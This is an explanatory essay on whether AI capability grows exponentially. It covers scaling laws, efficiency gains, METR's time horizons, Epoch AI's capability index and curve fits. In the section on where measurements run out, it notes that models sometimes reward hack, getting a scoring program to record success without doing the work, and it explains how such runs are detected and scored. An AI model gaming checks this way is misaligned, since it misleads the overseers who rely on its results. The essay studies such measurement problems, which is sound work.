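# Whether AI capability grows exponentially, and how to separate gains from scale from gains in efficiency

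## The two trends and the terms needed to tell them apart

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it, and can then write, code and answer questions. Since the late 2010s, the best models have become far more capable, while the resources needed to reach any given level of capability have fallen steeply. These two trends have different causes, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other, but people often call both exponential progress and treat them as one. This is easy to do when a small new model outscores a large old one.

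The frontier claim is that capability multiplies from one generation of models to the next. Frontier models are those at or near the highest measured capability on their release date. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the capability index of the research institute Epoch AI (*Our latest work*). The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In METR's original plot, the horizon doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and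 colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates METR's work with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgement. For example, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

The efficiency claim is that developers need fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and less computation over time to reach a fixed level of capability. For example, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with roughly 20 billion parameters, does substantially better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, although both used the same training compute. Estimates of the yearly fall in required compute range from about threefold, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu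 and colleagues, 2024), to between 16-fold and 60-fold, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The two estimates cover different years and different stages of training.

### Shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles in equal intervals: y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 2% annual interest, for example, take 35 years to double. Linear growth adds the same amount in every interval. Sigmoid growth looks exponential at the start, then levels off near a ceiling. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks.

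| Period | Linear | Exponential | Sigmoid, ceiling of 100 | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 14 | 29 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39 | 415 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72 | about 40,000 |

In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before it. The intervals add up to ten periods, so the curve reaches infinity at period 10, and no real quantity can follow it all the way. At period 2, the three curved columns are within about 10% of one another, and ordinary measurement error can hide that gap. When the logarithm of the quantity is plotted against time, exponential growth gives a straight line, a sigmoid bends downward, and faster-than-exponential growth bends upward. Telling these shapes apart takes several doublings of data.

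### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. N is the number of parameters. D is the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words into which software cuts the training text. C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the training takes, which researchers count in FLOP. A good approximation links them:

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six by counting operations. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N, bringing the total to 6N per token. The count leaves out the operations that relate each token to earlier ones in the text, which are a small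 share of the total when the model is wide compared with the length of the passage.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and N in this formula is the number of these active parameters. The total can be many times larger, so "a smaller model" is ambiguous unless one says whether the active or the total number shrank. More recently, developers have added a further training stage for reasoning models, largely reinforcement learning, in which the models learn to produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Applying 6ND to the original training text leaves out the compute used in that stage, and developers publish too little about it for Epoch AI to work out a reliable growth trend.

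### The scaling-law formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its parameters, data and compute. This error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token.

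Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss falls as a power law in N, D and C, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by only 5%. They concluded from their fits that a developer with more compute should put most of it into a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. Several large models of the next two years followed that pattern, with more parameters but still about 300 billion training tokens.

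In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned the advice. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the size of a model's updates during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than those of a run scheduled to end at that point. To test their finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests, including MMLU, where it scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points higher.

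Their formula for the loss is the one most later work builds on:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the constants to 240 data points reconstructed from a published graph and found that the original fit had stopped too early. The corrected version is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. These constants are quite uncertain (the standard error on B is more than half of B), so the worked figures below only illustrate the mechanism.

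For a fixed C, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Since α and β are nearly equal, the two penalties should be about the same size, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is nearly constant across budgets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the second result step by step. The ratio is about 20, and researchers call a run that meets it compute-optimal. In the corrected formula, Gopher has a parameter penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132, so the model was too large and trained on too little text. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.081 and 0.075.

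### Four changes that look alike

At least four things could explain why a new model scores higher than an old one, or scores the same with fewer parameters. The corrected formula quantifies three of them.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute, 6ND (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.30 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.000 |
| Gopher's loss, better balanced | 46 billion | 0.91 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.000 |
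| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.40 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla with ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.43 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.921 |
| Chinchilla's loss, each token worth two | 70 billion | 0.70 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |

**Spending more compute** moves a developer along an existing scaling law. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between parameters and data, lowers the predicted loss from 1.974 to 1.921, which removes about a third of the loss that training could still remove. The frontier advances, but reaching Chinchilla's level takes as much compute as before. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

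**Better methods** shift the scaling law itself, so the same compute produces a more capable model. In Amodei's example, a twofold improvement cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. In the last row of the table, a hypothetical advance, such as better filtering of the training text, makes each token as useful as two, so reaching Chinchilla's loss takes half the compute. Ho and colleagues build this into the formula by replacing N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow exponentially with the calendar year even if the actual amounts stay the same. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods and data have cut the compute needed for a fixed capability.

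*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares GPT-4 with GPT-2. GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much training compute, and better pretraining methods may have contributed another factor of 5 to 50. Multiplying these gives an effective increase in training compute of about 50,000 to 500,000 times, a little below the paper's range of 100,000 to 1 million.

Gains in efficiency depend on whether they are measured in dollars or in operations. Amodei counts new generations of chips among the things that shift his curve, which is reasonable in dollars, but cheaper chips don't change the number of operations needed to reach a given loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, shows how the two measures can lead to double counting. In its example, a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, and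 clever engineering brings it back to 60%. Someone might count that recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency and then multiply it by the growth in chips, although the company has only kept its old utilisation at a larger scale.

The shift may also not be parallel. A method that helps large runs more than small ones is a scale-dependent improvement, which makes gains from better methods harder to separate from gains from more compute. The essay imagines an architecture whose advantage is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. A developer who adopted it in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of its runs would appear, in a statistical series, to have gained a further factor of ten from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that suggest such effects are present in the historical record.

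**Trading parameters against data.** Many combinations of N and D give the same loss. In the table, a model with 46 billion parameters matches Gopher's predicted loss with a sixth of the parameters and half the compute, under the same formula. Whether to call this an efficiency gain is partly a matter of convention. Ho and colleagues count the correction from Kaplan's ratio to Hoffmann's as one, and estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the frontier models of the time. The saving was real, but developers can correct a bad ratio only once. After that, any move away from the optimal ratio raises the compute needed to reach the same loss. Many developers make such a move on purpose by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal so that it is cheaper to run.

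**Transferring capability from a larger model.** Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can look very efficient because the usual accounting counts only the compute for its own training run. If the teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the student took 10²⁴, the student appears to need a tenth of the compute, but the two together used 1.1 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI gives a stronger reason to treat distillation separately. A true efficiency gain reduces the compute needed for an existing level of capability and also lets the largest training run reach a new level. Distillation does only the first, so a developer whose largest run is 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use it to reach a higher level with the same compute. For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes distilled models before it relates capability to training compute.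 The distinction is hard to draw in practice because much modern training data comes from other models, and a developer who includes such text in an ordinary run is both improving the data and transferring capability from a teacher.

So only better methods are an efficiency gain in the strict sense, but three of the four changes can produce a smaller model that performs at the same level. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 shows why these changes are hard to separate. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while the optimum is about 20, so part of the newer model's advantage probably comes from a better balance of tokens to parameters. We can't tell from the two scores how much comes from better methods, or whether a larger model supplied any of the newer model's training text.

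### Why a forecaster needs the distinction

A hypothetical twelvefold annual growth in effective compute could come from fourfold growth in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, or from twofold growth in compute and a sixfold gain in efficiency. Once spending levels off, progress would continue at threefold a year in the first case and sixfold in the second. If much of the efficiency gain was scale-dependent, efficiency would also improve more slowly once compute levelled off, and both forecasts would be too high. The historical data are poor at separating these possibilities because, as Epoch AI points out, training runs grew and methods improved over the same years.

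Efficiency gains also don't necessarily make frontier models smaller or cheaper. Amodei argues that companies put the savings back into more capable models, because those are worth so much more, and end up spending more on training. The falling requirements for a given capability then mainly affect how soon a less wealthy developer can reproduce what frontier models could do a year or two earlier. A forecast of who will have a given capability therefore depends on that fall, including the part due to distillation, but a forecast of the highest capability anyone will reach should mostly exclude distillation.

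METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the acceleration since October 2025 at 1.9-fold on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very uncertain about that figure. A forecaster who extrapolated from compute alone would have missed the change. Outsiders cannot check the attribution because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

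## Measured capability over time, and why the choice of scale matters

METR needed a scale for measuring the size of improvements before it could say that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast. Most discussions use either METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from the model's results on many benchmarks. The time horizon has grown exponentially since GPT-4, while ECI has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year since late 2024. The two trends mostly show the same progress in different units, even though they seem to imply different rates of progress.

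### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It uses a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The suite METR adopted in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with about four attempts at each, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

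The AI models then attempt the same tasks. As METR explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff connect each model to software that lets it use tools, and run it six times on every task. They record whether it succeeds and ignore how long it takes. For each model they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from certain success on very short tasks to certain failure on very long ones:

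log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a human takes, in minutes. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which falls by β each time the task doubles in length. A more able model has a higher α. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that these families don't dominate the fit.

METR's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The odds there are one to one and their logarithm is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). A hypothetical model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷ minutes, or a little over two hours. Its predicted chance of success is 66% on a one-hour task and 37% on a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon, where the odds are four to one, is only 26 minutes.

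A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also differ greatly between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, it looked at the model's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the work, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, so they probably overstate how long an experienced colleague would need.

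### From many benchmarks to one index

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly everything and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI joins them into one long series with item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The model behind the index, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is

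score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Models scored on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. Suppose an old model and a middling one were both scored on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one were both scored on a hard benchmark. Adding the gap between old and middling to the gap between middling and new gives a comparison of the old and new models, even though they share no benchmark. The published fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. An algorithm adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are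 as close as possible to the real ones.

The scores do not determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. This does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because another convention would give a different percentage. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in the index over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

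A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability would predict, and worse on a test of interpreting images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the image test.

### Both series since GPT-4

The table compares the two measures. The horizons for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and those for the two Opus models include a correction METR made in March 2026. The index values and their 90% intervals are from Epoch AI, which scored GPT-6 Astra separately in September 2026.

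| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Version of METR's suite | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.1, January values | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 1.1, January values | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes | 1.0 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 1.1, January values | 150 (fixed) |
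| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 293 minutes | 1.1, corrected | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes | 1.1, corrected | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | none published | — | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | none published | — | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | November 2026 update | 167 |

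Horizon estimates depend on the version used. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the first suite and 214 on the second, a difference of more than half a doubling. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals, mostly because those intervals were wide. Correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293.

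GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. In that time the horizon grew 61-fold, from 3.5 to 214 minutes, which is about 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. ECI rose by 24 points, or between 20 and 29 given the uncertainty in GPT-4's score. ECI therefore rose about four points for each doubling of the horizon.

The rate of about four index points per doubling of the horizon holds up reasonably well elsewhere. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the index rose by five points and the horizon doubled 1.3 times, which is again about four points per doubling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. The line accounts for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), and its slope is equivalent to about 4.5 index points per doubling. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by 17 points and the horizon went from 214 minutes to about 40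 hours, or 3.5 doublings. That is closer to five points per doubling, but the 40 hours is a loose figure based on a "work week", and the two horizons come from different suites.

Epoch AI's index behaves roughly like the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so the same models can show exponential growth on METR's chart and nearly linear growth on Epoch AI's. Decibels are related to sound power in the same way. Each doubling of power adds about three decibels, so a noise that grows exponentially in watts grows linearly in decibels.

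Neither series has risen at a steady pace. ECI rose by only about four points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 20 in the 14 months to GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold a year. In METR's January 2026 values, the doubling time is 131 days if the trend starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024, or about sevenfold and seventeenfold a year. A doubling time therefore needs to be quoted with the years it covers. Statistical tests are needed to tell whether the change of pace amounts to a different kind of curve.

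The newest figure, from the November update, is a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which Faisal (2026) cites from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Epoch AI's 14 index points a year would imply one doubling every 3.4 to 3.9 months, at four to four and a half points per doubling, so the two measures still agree.

### Why percentages cannot settle the matter

A benchmark score expressed as a percentage cannot grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100. Suppose a model's capability rises by one unit a year in Epoch AI's formula, starting two units below the difficulty of a benchmark with a slope of 1. Its yearly scores will be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Capability rises steadily throughout, but someone who saw only the first three scores would report that they were roughly doubling every year. Someone who saw only the last three could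 report either that progress had stalled or that the error rate was falling by more than half every year.

Converting percentages to log-odds removes the bend but magnifies small errors near 0% and 100%. On the log-odds scale, going from 98% to 99% is as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. On a 100-question test, going from 98% to 99% takes one more correct answer, so one error in the answer key could produce or hide the gain. Errors in a benchmark can also keep the best possible score below 100%, and random guessing on a test with four options per question averages 25%.

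Any one test can also measure only a limited range of ability. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, even though GPT-2 is much better. Epoch AI's stitching avoids this problem by using other benchmarks on which the two models' scores differ. It is weakest at the top of the range, where the newest benchmarks have few good scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

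### Whether capability has a unit

Combining benchmarks into one scale removes the ceiling but doesn't supply a unit, which the exponential claim needs. A ranking is enough to say that one model is better than another. Saying that progress has sped up requires a scale on which a one-point gain means the same amount of improvement at the bottom as at the top. Saying that capability doubles also requires a true zero, so that "twice as capable" means something.

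ECI has no true zero, and its steps are equal only because the logistic formula defines them that way. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in much the same order, but the gaps between them would change. The formula also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched, and real benchmarks fit that curve with varying accuracy. The index also depends on which tests it includes. People write new benchmarks to separate the models of the day, and many written since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. If the mix of tests shifts towards what the newest models do best, the index can rise faster even if their broader ability doesn't. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from this shift.

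METR's scale measures tasks in minutes of human work, and the time people need tends to multiply as tasks get harder. Minutes have a true zero, and two hours is twice one hour, but that doesn't make a two-hour task twice as hard as a one-hour task. A translator might spend ten seconds on an easy sentence and 3,600 times as long, or ten hours, on a difficult poem, yet few translators would call the poem 3,600 times as hard. If each equal step in difficulty doubles the time people need, and AI ability rises steadily, then the time horizon will double at equal intervals. The exponential would then reflect how human working time grows with difficulty, and AI progress itself could be linear.

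Treating the horizon as a direct measure of capability also has the odd implication that a single update added more capability than all earlier work on AI combined. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and ten weeks later Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, a gain of 426 minutes. Any quantity that grows exponentially gains as much in each doubling as in all its earlier growth. Anyone who accepts this implication for AI should also accept that a student's last year of training adds more ability than all the years before it if it more than doubles the length of problem the student can handle.

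Much of the exponential claim survives this argument. The length of the tasks in METR's suite that frontier models complete half the time has still doubled every few months, and many kinds of error in the human times would not change that. If METR's contractors were three times too slow on every task, all the horizons would shrink to a third and the doubling time would stay the same. If the right measure were the square root of task length, growth would still be exponential, with a doubling time twice as long. Growth would become linear only on something like a logarithmic scale. The argument about human difficulty supports using such a scale, which is a problem for the stronger claim that capability itself grows exponentially, and we cannot determine from data on how AI models perform whether that scale is the right one.

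The trend is also still useful for forecasting. Extending the line on either chart gives about the same date for when models will complete month-long software tasks, and doing so doesn't require deciding what capability really is. But a doubling of task length does not show that AI has become twice as useful or twice as intelligent. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons at any given date. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) used OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models complete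 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but if the gap persists, the doubling time for tasks that a program can check will be a poor guide to the doubling time for research.

Claims of acceleration are more fragile than the exponential claim, because stretching one part of the scale can create or remove a change of slope. METR's result for Anthropic, which is one such claim, is based on growth on Anthropic's own version of ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the company had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". That estimate assumes that a point gained in 2026 is worth as much as one gained in 2024. It also depends on which models one counts. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards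 Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as a one-off jump with Claude Mythos followed by the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this reading out. If the slope on the index had doubled for the whole frontier, the horizon's doubling time should have halved, since each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four points. It was 3.6 months in November, against about four months before. But METR's horizons cover public models from several companies, so they don't contradict a speed-up inside one of them.

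### What a doubling of human time is worth

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test whether equal steps on METR's chart are equal increases in difficulty for the models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a curve shared by all the models, which had to rise but otherwise took its shape from the data. In their more elaborate version, each task also has its own hidden difficulty, which can differ from what its length predicts.

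The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Of the 5.9 doublings between GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's of 214 minutes, 3.1 lie below 30 minutes, so more than half of the apparent advance was in the range where longer tasks were barely harder.

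To check whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted each version on four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Their versions scored better on average than METR's approach on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest models the methods give nearly the same estimates, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part.

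Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After they stretched and shifted this scale to match the logarithm of METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's horizons matched the rescaled abilities more closely than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons. They think METR's chart may in effect be measuring ability on an abstract scale, with minutes as labels. This supports the argument about units, because the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart is also nearly straight when plotted as estimated ability.

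Nguyen and Fithian's finding concerns how much each step on the scale is worth, and they explicitly leave the exponential growth over time unchallenged. Neither their fit nor METR's uses release dates, so that growth is an observation about the results. They also assume that the tasks represent real work and that human time is a meaningful measure of it, which other critics question.

### Where the measurements run out

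The largest problem in measuring the newest models is a lack of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used.

The reason is that when a model succeeds on most of the available tasks, its fitted curve crosses 50% at or beyond the end of the data, so the estimated horizon depends on how steeply the curve falls. If a model completes 65% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is about 16 hours with the slope from the earlier example (β = 0.6), but about 33 hours with a slope of 0.3. The choice between these slopes depends on a handful of long tasks, and one faulty task can move the result by hours.

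Cheating makes this worse. Models sometimes get the scoring program to record a success without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Suppose that in the same example, with a slope of 0.6, the 65% includes 15 percentage points of cheating. The horizon would be about 16 hours if METR counted those runs as successes, about 12 if it left them out, and about 8 if it counted them as failures. The choice of scoring rule can therefore change the horizon by a factor of two, which is about four months of the trend. Its effect on the doubling time depends on whether newer models cheat more often than older ones. If they do, counting cheating as success makes progress look faster than it was.

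The longer tasks in METR's November update raise the limit on the horizons it can measure, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates of how long people would need. Paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, and any error in the estimates carries over into the measured horizon. Success is also harder to measure on the update's open-ended tasks, such as grading philosophical arguments, where models did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their title, writing that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Nguyen and Fithian, whose data stop at about 30 hours of human time, see no reason in advance to expect the same relation between length and difficulty in longer tasks. If there is another range beyond that point where difficulty barely rises with length, horizons could shoot up with little change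 in the models. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the trend could appear to stall while the models keep improving.

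## Curve fits: exponential, levelling off or accelerating

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that a curve that levels off fits METR's time horizons better than an exponential does. Two months later, Epoch AI examined a newer version of the same series, along with three other measures, and found that progress had sped up. The two studies tried different curves and measured fit differently, and neither included many models.

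### A sigmoid through 15 models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted a sigmoid to the models' 50% horizons:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the rise is and when it happens. The horizon gains the most minutes per month at the inflection point, and the gains shrink after that. METR's own attempt to fit a sigmoid had put this point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

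They compared the curves by mean squared error, the gap between each measured horizon and the curve, squared and averaged over the models. The error was 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential. All the horizons in the data were under three hours, so these figures must be in square minutes, which makes the typical miss about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

Much of that gap comes from how the fits were scored. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizon itself. In the data they used, GPT-5's horizon is about 25 times GPT-4's, so a curve that misses both by 10% is penalised more than 600 times as heavily for GPT-5. The sigmoid could therefore miss every early model by a large factor and still score well, as long as it passed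 close to the newest few. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR's exponential was not meant to minimise this kind of error.

Logarithms also suit the data better. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. An error of 20 minutes would be unremarkable for GPT-5 but far too large for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, yet squared error measured in minutes counts both the same.

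Judging the curves on the data used to fit them also favours the sigmoid. A sigmoid is almost exactly an exponential long before its inflection point, so one with a high enough ceiling can imitate any exponential as closely as one likes. If both curves are fitted by minimising the same error, the sigmoid can't do worse. A fairer test would be to hide some models, fit the curves to the rest and see which curve better predicts the hidden ones. Ge and colleagues, who had only 15 points, did not attempt this.

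They acknowledge that data alone cannot rule out either shape and that continued exponential growth is plausible. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but the aim stated in its abstract is still to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

### Several sigmoids multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau. A new technology often improves quickly at first and slows as its possibilities run out, and a series that looks exponential may consist of several such technologies, each taking over from the last. They express this as

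h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

where b is the ability of the base model, r is the contribution of reasoning training, and both are sigmoids. For models without reasoning training, the r term is zero. The two parts multiply because reasoning is of little use to a weak base model and of great use to a strong one.

Their theorem covers a simplified case, a product of k sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Before the first inflection point, the product grows by a factor of about e^k per unit of time. Each time a sigmoid passes its inflection point, it stops adding to the growth and the exponent falls by one. With three sigmoids, the product grows by a factor of about 20 per unit of time, then about 7, then about 3, and then levels off within a factor of four of its ceiling. Someone watching the early stages would see rapid growth with no obvious sign that it would end.

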